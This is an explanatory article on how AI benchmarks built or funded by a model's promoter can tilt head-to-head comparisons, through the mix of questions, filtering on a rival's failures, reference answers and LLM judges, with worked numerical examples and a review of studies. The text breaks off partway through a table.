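# When the Team Promoting an AI Model Also Builds the Test: Fairness in Head-to-Head Benchmark Comparisons

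## What a benchmark consists of and who builds it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of test items together with the rules for running models on them and scoring the results. Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish benchmark scores to show what a new model can do and how it compares with rivals. Customers use the same scores to choose between products. A head-to-head comparison tests two or more models on the same items, and its result may be a ranking, a gap in scores or a win rate. Sometimes the company that announces the result also wrote the test, paid for it, or took the questions from its own customers. This can affect which model comes first even if nobody cheats, depending on what goes into the benchmark and who makes the decisions.

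### The parts of a benchmark

*BetterBench*, an assessment of 24 AI benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, defines a benchmark mainly as a dataset and a metric. A head-to-head comparison needs more than these two components. The dataset consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. An item usually comes with a reference answer, either the correct answer or a grading rubric (a list of things a good response should contain). A scoring rule turns the match between output and reference answer into points, and a second language model, the LLM judge, often applies it. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which each model runs. Somebody also has to choose which models to compare.

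Suppose a company sells a model that answers gardeners' questions and wants to show that the model beats the big general-purpose chatbots. The company writes a test of ten questions, one of which is "When should I prune my apple tree?"

The company took this question from its customers, who mostly live in England, but it could have chosen a question about another plant, such as a mango tree. Its horticulturist wrote the reference answer, "in winter, between November and March", which is right for pruning an ordinary apple tree in England. It is six months off for New Zealand, and incomplete for trees grown flat against a wall, which need their main pruning in summer. Suppose a chatbot replies, "In winter, but in late summer if the tree grows against a wall." It gets the point if the scoring rule only requires agreement with the reference answer about winter, but gets nothing if the rule takes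 the point away for advice that the reference answer lacks, even though the chatbot's answer is arguably better. The harness allows one reply per question, so a chatbot that first asks where the gardener lives also gets nothing. The company tested the free version of each competing chatbot because its customers use those versions.

Suppose the company's model and the first chatbot each gave seven good answers out of ten, but the stricter scoring rule disqualifies two of the chatbot's. The score is now seven to five, and the company can announce that its model scores 40% higher than a leading chatbot. Each decision that led to this result can be reasonably defended. The customers do live in England, and plenty of people dislike advice they did not ask for.

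The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union pool their work on testing, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It lists among the decisions in any evaluation which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the models and how to score the outputs. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

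### Builders and promoters

The builder of a benchmark is the team that writes, commissions or selects its items and scoring rules. A promoter is a team with an interest in a particular model looking better than its rivals. A promoter-built test is one whose builder is also the promoter of one of the models being compared. The gardening company's test is a pure case, while real tests are promoter-built to varying degrees.

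The overlap is closest when the promoter writes the test. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, has its own coding model, Composer, and its own benchmark, CursorBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes CursorBench as Cursor's internal evaluation suite, with tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor's trials of the model Claude Fable 5, mentions that Cursor runs all models through CursorBench. Whether CursorBench counts as a promoter-built test depends on which models are being compared. Cursor has no entry of its own when Claude Fable 5 is compared with another outside model, but it does when Composer is included.

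*IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that businesses buy, is a borderline case. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and they rank eleven systems from other companies, several of which compete with Iterate.ai. They disclosed the conflict of interest and reported that Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models. They also left their own product out of the paper, so the ranking cannot show it winning, though Iterate.ai could still profit if a competitor does badly.

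Paying for a test is a looser connection than writing one, but it can still bring considerable control. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch AI may test any model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got an answer only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. As a result, early readers and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know who the sponsor was. Even after revealing OpenAI's involvement, Epoch AI did not explain who owned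 the problems or who could see the solutions until it published the later statement.

A promoter can also supply the queries from its own product. Perplexity sells a "deep research" system, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems on 100 tasks built from requests by Perplexity's users. Nine of the paper's ten authors work at Perplexity, and Perplexity's system came first with 70.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools at 59.8%. The source of the queries may not explain this lead, because the team also made choices that should make the test harder for Perplexity in particular. It sampled requests where users had been dissatisfied with Perplexity's answer, and it revised any task on which Perplexity's system scored above 90%. Other choices could favor Perplexity. The mix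 of subjects reflects what its customers ask about, and the team expanded the requests with the kind of detail associated with successful results on Perplexity.

Shared staff are a still weaker link between a benchmark's builder and a model's promoter. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions, and the last-listed author of its paper is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Hendrycks has also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety since 2023, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor profile. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he had also become an adviser to Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, is another author of the exam. Scientific American reported that Musk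 and his team talked about Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam when xAI launched the model. Hendrycks's role at xAI is not evidence that any question favours Grok, and a safety adviser on those terms has little to gain from a high score.

Finally, a promoter can let others build all the tests and still skew the comparison by choosing which results to publish. If two equally good models are compared on 20 benchmarks, and each benchmark's winner is decided by a separate fair coin toss, a given model has a 99.4% chance of winning at least five. So each company can almost certainly publish an accurate table of five benchmarks, all won by its own model. Results on real benchmarks are correlated, which makes this kind of selection less reliable, but real companies also have more than 20 benchmarks to choose from.

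### Home advantage, contamination, overfitting and fraud

Critics of benchmark claims tend to run several complaints together. They are worth separating, since a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Home advantage is the part of a model's lead that appears on its promoter's test but not on tests built by others. Composer 2.5 may be an example. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, it came third on several coding tests from outside Cursor, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but first on CursorBench when every model ran at default settings. However, the tests differ in more than who built them. CursorBench consists of ambiguous tasks that span several files, and a model that was really better at such tasks would show the same pattern of results.

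Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. A model that saw the answers during training may recall them without being able to work them out. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that public test sets often end up in training data, sometimes by accident. This can help any model, including those of the builder's rivals. Access to the answers does not by itself mean that a developer trained on them. OpenAI could see most of the FrontierMath solutions, but Epoch AI stated, in the discussion under a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept this agreement, but its access does not prove that it broke it.

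Overfitting means fitting a model, or its prompts and tools, so closely to one test that the gains do not carry over to others. A team that tries forty versions of a prompt on the same hundred items and keeps the best-scoring one has probably overfitted a little, even if the model never trained on those items. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test, with effects similar to memorisation. The usual defence is a held-out test set that nobody who trains, tunes or selects the model may see until the final measurement.

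Fraud requires intent to mislead, as when a company reports scores from a specially prepared version of its model and lets readers believe they are getting the same one. *The Benchmark Trap* cites "the admitted manipulation of benchmark results to exaggerate Llama 4's capabilities" as a real case of deliberate distortion (Llama 4 is a Meta model), but says that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

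The gardening company has done none of the last three things. Even if its horticulturist wrote ten new questions that no model had seen and no engineer had tuned for, the test would still have the English customers, the strict scoring rule and the single reply.

### How common the overlap is

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) give the best count so far of the benchmarks that AI developers mention when they release models, in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They went through the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by hand and found 231 benchmarks. The releases came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

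Of these, 36 (about 16%) were built wholly or partly by a developer that then tested its own model on them. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks it had created.

More benchmark authors now work in industry than in academia. Across all the benchmarks in the survey, 43.9% of authors are in industry and 39.0% are in academia. For benchmarks from 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the benchmarks that Western developers highlight, the industry share is 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those from 2025. These figures count authors rather than benchmarks, so papers with long author lists weigh more. An author in industry also isn't necessarily promoting a model, since many work for companies with no model in the comparison.

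Choosing among other people's tests seems more common than writing one's own. Only one developer mentions each of 146 benchmarks (63.2% of the total), and 89 benchmarks appear in just one model release. Even if the 146 include all 36 benchmarks that the developers created themselves, at least 110 were built by somebody else and used by only one of the 11 developers. Some of this is innocent, because a benchmark for generating video is of no use to a company whose models only write text. Still, a reader comparing two models from their announcements will often find few tests in common. Developers also differ over what a test measures. LiveCodeBench presents its benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that use it do so, and others file it under reasoning or another category.

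Baack and colleagues also see a trend towards self-made tests, because 52.8% of the 36 tests that developers made themselves date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the survey. But this gap could arise without a trend. A company can include its own test in an announcement on the day it finishes it, while an outsider's test has to get noticed first, so the newest tests in any year's announcements would probably include a large share of self-made ones. Baack and colleagues list the single year of data as a limitation that prevents them from studying changes over time.

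They acknowledge other limits. They read press releases and company blogs but not model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers report further results, so the survey covers what companies advertise but not everything they disclose. Only one author sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test, though the others reviewed the results. One of the three used to work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is among the 11 developers.

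The survey's larger gap, for judging fairness, is its scope. The figure of 36 covers tests that a developer helped to create. It does not separately track sponsorship, queries from a developer's own product or shared advisers, and the sample leaves out companies such as Perplexity and Cursor, which sell products for particular kinds of work. The count also does not measure how many points developers gain from their own tests, which requires comparing the same models on other people's tests.

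## How the choice of questions decides the winner

Most benchmarks mix several kinds of question, and most announcements report a single overall score. That score averages a model's accuracy on each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the test. If two models are each better at different kinds of question, the builder's choice of shares can determine which one scores higher, even if every question is sound and every answer is marked correctly.

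### How weights set the order

Suppose two models answer tax advisers' questions. Some questions are routine lookups, such as the deadline for a form, and the rest are complex cases. Model G, a general-purpose model, scores 80% on lookups and 70% on complex cases. Model S, a specialised model, scores 90% and 55%.

If w is the share of questions that are lookups, G's overall score is 80w + 70(1 − w) = 70 + 10w, and S's is 90w + 55(1 − w) = 55 + 35w. The two scores are equal when w is 0.6.

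| Share of lookups | G's score | S's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 65.5% | G leads by 7.5 points |
| 60% | 76% | 76% | Tie |
| 80% | 78% | 83% | S leads by 5 points |

S's lead is 25w − 15 points, so a builder who is free to choose w can get anything from a 15-point win for G to a 10-point win for S, but nothing outside that range. The gap between two overall scores is a weighted average of the gaps on each kind of item, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of those gaps, however many kinds the test has. A model that is better on every kind of item therefore wins under any weights.

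How much the weights matter therefore depends on how often two models each beat the other on some kinds of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the items of 54 existing benchmarks by subject, skill and other features, and compares 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on a selection of them. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) change order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Models with close overall scores can also have different strengths. Among pairs whose overall scores on English questions were within five points of each other, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points on an average subject.

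Some of these reversals are probably noise, since two nearly equal models can swap places by chance on a limited sample. The subject labels are also imperfect, because they came from a classifier that was right about 87% of the time. The 15 models are small by current standards, and the leading models may swap places more or less often.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how much each subject counts in it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that 65.1% of the English items it examined fall outside the subjects their benchmark advertises. ToolBench, for instance, includes items that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Tests used to summarise general ability also differ widely in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of MixEval and of MMLU.

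### Honest routes to a favourable mix

A promoter can end up with a favourable w without ever calculating it. Suppose customers of the company behind S complain about wrong deadlines, and its engineers spend six months fixing the problem. When the company then writes a test, its staff know a lot about deadlines, including which ones a model is likely to get wrong, so they write many good questions about them. The questions are new, so there is no contamination. But G's engineers spent the same six months on other complaints, and the test covers few of those.

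Software engineering offers a documented case of tests that grew up alongside the products they measure. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five collections of programming mistakes in deep-learning systems. Researchers use these collections to compare tools that locate or repair such mistakes. Each entry pairs a faulty program with a fixed one, usually taken from a question and answer on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. By their count, the creators of four of the five collections built them to evaluate their own approach. (They include TFBugs2018 in the four, although they list its purpose elsewhere as fault analysis, and it came from a study of bugs rather than from the makers of a tool.)

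Jahangirova and colleagues compared 305 entries with their original sources. Only 47 (15.4%) met all four conditions for realism: the faulty code, the fix and the training data had to match the source, and the training data had to be realistic. In DeepLocalize, the creators had sometimes reduced the amount of training data in the faulty program, which probably added a second cause of poor performance to the one in the original report. They had also made up around a third of the fixes that didn't match the source. Jahangirova and colleagues see a risk of "unconscious bias" towards faults and fixes that show off the creators' own tool.

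The study's figures allow a rough check on this. In the three collections that came with a tool (DeepLocalize, DeepFD and SFData), the faulty program and the fix both match the source in 63 of 216 entries, or 29%. In the two that came without one (TFBugs2018 and Defects4ML), they match in 64 of 89, or 72%. The gap fits the suspicion of bias, but there are other possible explanations. SFData, by far the largest of the three, concerns mismatched array sizes, and its creators may not have cared about other settings. Nobody ran the tools on both the altered and the original faults, so the study shows that there was room for bias but doesn't measure whether any tool gained an advantage.

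Customers can also skew the choice of questions, because they tend to take a question to the tool that handled similar ones well. A company's logs therefore overrepresent what its product is good at. If 80% of the questions that reach S are lookups, against 30% of those that reach G, each company can test both products on a random sample from its own logs, truthfully say that it used real users' questions, and win. S leads by 5 points on the sample from its logs, and G leads by 7.5 on the sample from its own.

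Perplexity's DRACO benchmark tests research systems on tasks from Perplexity's users, and Zhong and colleagues matched its mix of ten domains to Perplexity's own traffic. Perplexity's system came first in all ten domains, so reweighting them could have changed the size of its lead but could not have put another system ahead. The choice of questions could still affect the result within a domain if, for example, the finance questions that people bring to Perplexity differ from those they take elsewhere. The dispute over clinical tools, discussed later, is partly about queries drawn from rival platforms.

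Finally, a company can leave unpublished the tests it lost, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Suppose the company that makes S writes two equally long tests, one of lookups and one of complex cases. On the two combined, G scores 75% and S scores 72.5%. If the company publishes only the lookups, S goes from losing by 2.5 points to winning by 10. This needn't involve bad faith. When a company's own model does badly on a draft test, the staff will naturally suspect the test and look for mistakes, which they wouldn't do if the model had done well. Most drafts have mistakes, whichever model does better on them, so the staff will find some and may drop the test.

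### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Many builders want harder tests because leading models get nearly everything right on older ones. A common method is to run a model on a large pool of candidate questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. The builder therefore also chooses which model to use as the filter.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions. Models A and B each answer 600 correctly, and they are both right on 450. A alone is right on 150, B alone is right on 150, and both are wrong on 250. The models have the same accuracy on the full pool, but either can come out ahead depending on which questions the test builders keep.

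| Items the builder keeps | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Those A missed | 400 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Those B missed | 400 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Those A got right | 600 | 100% | 75% |
| All except those both got right | 550 | 27.3% | 27.3% |

If a team promoting model B keeps only the questions that model A got wrong, it can accurately describe the result as a set of hard questions that a leading model fails. But A scores zero because of how the team chose the questions.

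The rule in the last row is fairer to A and B. Dropping the items that both models got right removes the same number of correct answers from each, so it can't change their order. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, applies this rule to its multiple-choice questions, discarding those that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered correctly. A model that wasn't used for filtering can still benefit. Suppose a model C is also right on 600 of the 1,000 items, including 400 of the 450 that A and B both got right. Its other 200 correct answers give it 36.4% on the remaining 550 items, about nine points more than A or B, though all three scored 60% on the full pool.

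A model often gives different answers to the same question on different runs, which weakens this effect. Suppose A always gets 500 of the items right, never gets 300 right, and has an even chance on the other 200, so it averages 600. On the filtering run it misses about 400 items, made up of the 300 it never gets right and about 100 of the 200 uncertain ones. On a second run it gets about 50 of those 100 right, so it scores 12.5% on the filtered set instead of zero. If B's answers don't change, A is still 25 points behind. If A instead had a 60% chance on every item, filtering on its failures would remove items at random, and A would score about 60% again.

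*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 academic questions, shows the softening in practice. For most questions, Phan and colleagues required every filter model to answer incorrectly. The filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models for questions without images. To allow for lucky guesses, a multiple-choice question could be kept if one model answered it correctly. On the finished exam, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers.

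It is hard to tell from Phan and colleagues' results how much the filter distorted the ranking. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were not used to filter the questions, scored 3.0% and 6.6%, both below o1. On the text-only questions o3-mini scored 13.4%, but it is newer than o1, so it may have beaten o1 because it is more capable, because it was not used in the filter, or both. Phan and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

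A promoter handicaps its own model when it favors questions that the model answers poorly. Zhong and colleagues did this twice with DRACO. They chose requests from users unhappy with Perplexity's answer, and they sent tasks back to the experts for revision if Perplexity scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. Perplexity still finished 11.5 points ahead of Gemini Deep Research, its closest rival among the dedicated research products.

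The handicap is smaller than it looks, though. The unhappy users wrote in September and October 2025, and the Perplexity system in the final comparison ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both released later. Selecting tasks based on an old version's failures mainly handicaps that version, and can even favor the new one if the company has since worked on those failures. The 90% rule is a more direct handicap, although it led the experts to revise tasks rather than drop them.

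### What filters have done to real rankings

The classic study of this problem predates chatbots. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four language-understanding test sets and filtered each with 18 models in turn. Their method, adapted from the AFLite algorithm, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy questions remain.

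Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. But filtering put the model used as the filter at the greatest disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues evaluated a model on a test they had filtered with the same base model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

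Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations for that last finding. Each filter may favour some models over others, or the filtered tests may be so hard that all the scores bunch together and a handful of answers can change the ranking. The surviving items were also the ones on which human annotators most often disagreed, so some of the "hard" questions may have had debatable answers.

Phang and colleagues also looked at two adversarially collected test sets, for which people wrote questions to try to fool a model as it answered them. The results suggested the same pattern. RoBERTa-large, the model that writers had tried to fool in the later rounds of the ANLI test, scored well below chance on those rounds. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because there were so few tests of this type. They advised evaluating a wide range of models and not measuring a test's difficulty with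 the model that helped create it.

Those were small models that needed separate training for each task, so newer evidence is more useful for judging today's benchmarks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges to remove those a model can answer from the four options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times, in random orders and without the question, and dropped the question if the model picked the right option at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku was right 20.4% of the time when given only the options, less than the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 was still right 51.5% of the time.

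The filter also put models that answer like Haiku at a greater disadvantage. The more often a model's blind choices agreed with Haiku's, the more its blind accuracy dropped from the discarded items to the kept ones. The correlation across twelve models was 0.892, but it falls to 0.577 without one model that chose option A almost every time. Mistral's Pixtral Large agreed with Haiku more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, even though Anthropic developed both Sonnet and Haiku.

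The ordinary exam, with the questions visible, matters more to a buyer, and Ovcharov's figures for it are less alarming. Haiku scored 80.5% on a sample of the discarded items and 57.5% on a sample of the kept ones. That is a big drop, but three of the other twelve models dropped further. Haiku ranked fourth of the thirteen models on the discarded items and fifth on the kept ones, half a point behind Amazon's Nova Pro. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. However, this filter removed items that Haiku could guess, not all the items it could answer, so it is milder than the filter in the example of A and B.

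Some filtering barely changes the ranking. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 items to 7,262 harder ones. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the top three stayed the same and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Many of the removed items had become too easy. Items that almost every model gets right add about the same amount to every score, so removing them should barely affect the ranking. Filtering can distort the ranking when it selects items based on one model's particular mistakes.

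Such a filter also changes the mix of items, which again raises the problem of weights. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests how well LLM judges choose the better of two answers. Its main hard subset contains the 245 items (of 2,092) that at least one of the seven judges under test got wrong. The paper acknowledges that this biases the subset towards those judges' weaknesses, and adds a second hard subset of 139 items, built with a different procedure that alters existing answers. In the first subset, 62.0% of the items involve made-up facts and 6.5% involve reversed logic. In the second, the shares are 28.1% and 25.2%. A judge that is good at spotting made-up facts but poor at logic would do better on the first. Neither mix is correct, since the second partly reflects which alterations the generating model managed to make.

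Builders sometimes do the opposite and keep only the questions a model gets right. They do this to remove questions with wrong reference answers, since they expect that a strong model is unlikely to make the same mistake as the person or model that wrote the question. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) keeps only physics problems that GPT-5 solved. In the example above, the same rule gives A 100% and B 75%. The paper warns that its problems probably favour the model families that generated or filtered them, and says the problems are meant for training, not benchmarking. If a promoter used its own model for this kind of quality check on a benchmark, that model would gain a large advantage.

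*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of whether models refuse harmful medical requests, tries to measure this kind of advantage. Its builders kept only requests that at least two of five model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) had refused. They then compared 15 models from these families with Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, three general-purpose models from other families. They reasoned that if the filter gave the five families a systematic advantage, all five should score above the other three models.

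That criterion could miss a real advantage, because a family that was weak to begin with can gain a few points from the filter and still finish below the outsiders. The families that refuse most often also have the most influence over which requests a two-refusal rule keeps, so a biased filter might help some of the five much more than others. Running all the models on the requests that the filter removed would be a better check.

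### When a choice of mix is legitimate

Every benchmark builder, independent or not, has to choose how much weight to give each kind of question, as the difference between Chatbot Arena and MMLU shows. A promoter can use this to argue that its own choice is no worse than anyone else's. Giving every category the same weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on how the questions are divided into categories. With one category for lookups and one for complex cases, equal weights put G ahead by 2.5 points. If the lookups are split into "deadlines" and "tax rates", with each model equally accurate on both, equal weights for the three categories put S ahead by 1.7 points.

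A mix of questions is legitimate when the builder states what use it represents and bases the weights on something other than the models' results. If a tax firm counts its questions for a month and finds that 80% are lookups, S is five points better for that firm, even though the makers of S ran the test and G would win at a firm with harder cases.

Even an accurate count of each type of question doesn't settle how to weight them, because the most frequent questions may not be the most important. Suppose the same firm decides that a mistake on a complex case costs three times as much as one on a lookup, and weights the items accordingly. The lookups' share of the total weight falls from 80% to 57%, and G leads by 0.7 points. Both weightings are defensible, but the firm should choose between them based on its costs, before it sees which model each one favours.

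A company's own traffic is good evidence of what its current customers ask, and it can support the claim that those customers would be worse off with a rival. It is much weaker evidence that the product is better in general, or better for people who now use something else, because the logs don't include those people's questions. Problems usually start when an announcement calls the product "better" without adding "on our users' questions".

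Filtering on a rival's failures is harder to justify by real-world use, since hardly anyone asks only the questions that one particular product gets wrong. B's score of 37.5% is still very useful to a firm that already uses A and wants a second tool for whatever A can't handle. But the firm can't use that score to decide whether to replace A with B, because it leaves out the 150 items that A would get right and B would get wrong.

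Choosing the weights after seeing the scores is the clearest abuse, and outsiders can rarely detect it. A builder can rule it out by publishing the weights, the filter models and the list of planned tests before running the comparison. Publishing the results for each kind of item helps even without that advance disclosure. A reader who knows that G and S tie when 60% of the questions are lookups can choose between them by roughly estimating the share of lookups among their own questions, without relying on the builder's weights.

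## How reference answers and scoring favour the builder's model

The marking in the tax example was assumed to be accurate. In practice, the builder also decides what counts as a good answer, and often uses its own model to help with the reference answers, the scoring or both. This can put the builder's model ahead even when the mix of questions is fair.

### Rubrics and house style

Suppose the gardening company awards up to three points for correct advice and one for a safety warning, because it trained its own model to mention ladders and sharp tools. A rival chatbot gives the same advice without the warning, so it scores three points to the company's four. The rival's developer trained its chatbot to leave out warnings it considers needless. If that developer had written the rubric, it might have given the fourth point to answers without them, and the scores would be reversed.

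Answer length is another feature of a model's style that can affect its score. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may well be more useful to a doctor, but a promoter whose model writes long answers has little incentive to check whether they are.

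The wording of a broad rubric may matter less. Ansari and colleagues had given the judges five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. When they removed the criteria for 100 of the questions and asked only about overall quality, the rankings agreed with the earlier ones on 91.5% of pairs of answers. A judge has a lot of freedom in applying a criterion like "completeness" but almost none in applying "mentions ladder safety", so the result provides little evidence about detailed rubrics, where a developer's habits have the most influence.

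### Reference answers from a contestant

Writing reference answers is slow, so a builder may ask its own model to draft them. Suppose model A drafts 100 reference answers, gets 88 right, and then gives the same 100 answers when it takes the test. Model B answers 90 questions correctly, including 80 that A got right and 10 of the 12 that A got wrong.

| Reference answers | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
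| A's drafts, unchecked | 100% | 80% |
| Six of A's 12 mistakes corrected | 94% | 85% |
| All 12 corrected | 88% | 90% |

(The middle row assumes that B was right on five of the six corrected questions, and B never makes the same mistake as A.) B is the better model, but it loses by 20 points if nobody checks the drafts and by nine if a reviewer catches half the mistakes.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *SILENCER*. They divided each model's accuracy on a benchmark by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on it, so a model that scores 66% where the average is 60% gets a relative score of 1.10. They defined self-bias as a model's relative score on a benchmark it generated minus its relative score on a human-made benchmark for the same task. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language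 understanding. When the reference average is 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one component at a time. To test for style, they had each model reword human-written questions. To test for choice of topic, they kept each model's own questions but had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, stand in for human annotators to reword and answer them. To test for wrong reference answers, they paired human-written questions with each model's answers.

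| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong reference answers make up 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough, because the three effects in mathematics add up to more than the total self-bias and so must overlap, and because o3-mini may share some mistakes with the two other OpenAI models in the study. Yuan and colleagues also found signs of contamination in the human-made benchmarks used as the baseline, which raises some models' scores there and hides part of their self-bias.

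Their remedy is to have several models write the test together. The models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and revise their reference answers after seeing the others' answers. In mathematics, these steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing items from several models into one benchmark lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the models whose results agreed best with the overall results lowered it to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between the models' scores on the generated benchmarks and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

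Mixing test material written by several models mostly works by spreading the advantage among them. If five models each write a fifth of the test, each has an advantage on its own fifth and a disadvantage on the rest. A sixth model, from a developer that wasn't involved, has no advantage on any part. The method is therefore better for comparing the five with each other than for comparing them with the sixth.

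### Good answers that nobody labelled

When a question has too many possible answers for anyone to check them all, builders often use pooling, which means collecting candidate answers from a few systems and having people label only those.

In *Efficient Discovery and Effective Evaluation of Visual Perceptual Similarity*, Barkan, Reiss and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for taking a photo of a garment and finding similar-looking garments among 52,712 photos. Labelling every pair for 2,000 starting photos would take more than 100 million judgments, so they had six image models suggest their closest matches, and fashion experts labelled the resulting 54,170 pairs. The experts found 85% of them similar, compared with about 0.1% of randomly chosen pairs, so pooling the models' suggestions saved a lot of labelling.

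A seventh model's top five suggestions may all be excellent, but if none of the six original models suggested them, they have no labels. The usual measure, the hit rate, counts them as misses. Barkan and colleagues therefore also report ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random similar photo above a random dissimilar one. It can be calculated from labelled pairs alone, so unlabelled suggestions don't lower a model's score.

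| Model | Helped build the pool | Hit rate (top 5) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | Yes | 92.3 | 75.5 |
| BEiT, three retrained versions | No | 34.6–38.7 | 71.0–72.9 |
| DINO | Yes | 91.9 | 70.4 |
| DINO, retrained on clothing categories | No | 4.3 | 71.0 |
| DINO, retrained with its original method | No | 88.2 | 69.2 |

Retraining DINO on clothing categories seems to ruin it by hit rate but makes almost no difference by ROC-AUC. The last row is an exception among the newcomers, probably because that version still suggests many of the same photos as the original DINO. ROC-AUC isn't conclusive, though, because it depends on which dissimilar photos the builder uses. When Barkan and colleagues drew these at random from further down the models' rankings, the category-trained DINO scored 8.5 points below the original.

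A rubric for written answers can have the same gap. If a builder compiles the rubric from the good points in its own model's answers, a rival gets no credit for a good point that the builder's model never made. The gardening company's stricter rule on pruning even penalised such a point.

### When one model writes the test and judges it

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a single model both writes the questions and scores the answers. It compares GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of its five authors work at Google.

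The task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Xu and colleagues avoided languages with plenty of training data because all three models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves little room for bias to show. For each language, each model wrote 200 texts. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written it scored the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues converted the scores into ranks, with 1 the best, and calculated:

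self-bias = the model's average rank on its own benchmark − the mean of its average ranks on the other models' benchmarks

A negative number means that the model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it.

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's benchmark | Rank on GPT-4.1's benchmark | Rank on Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
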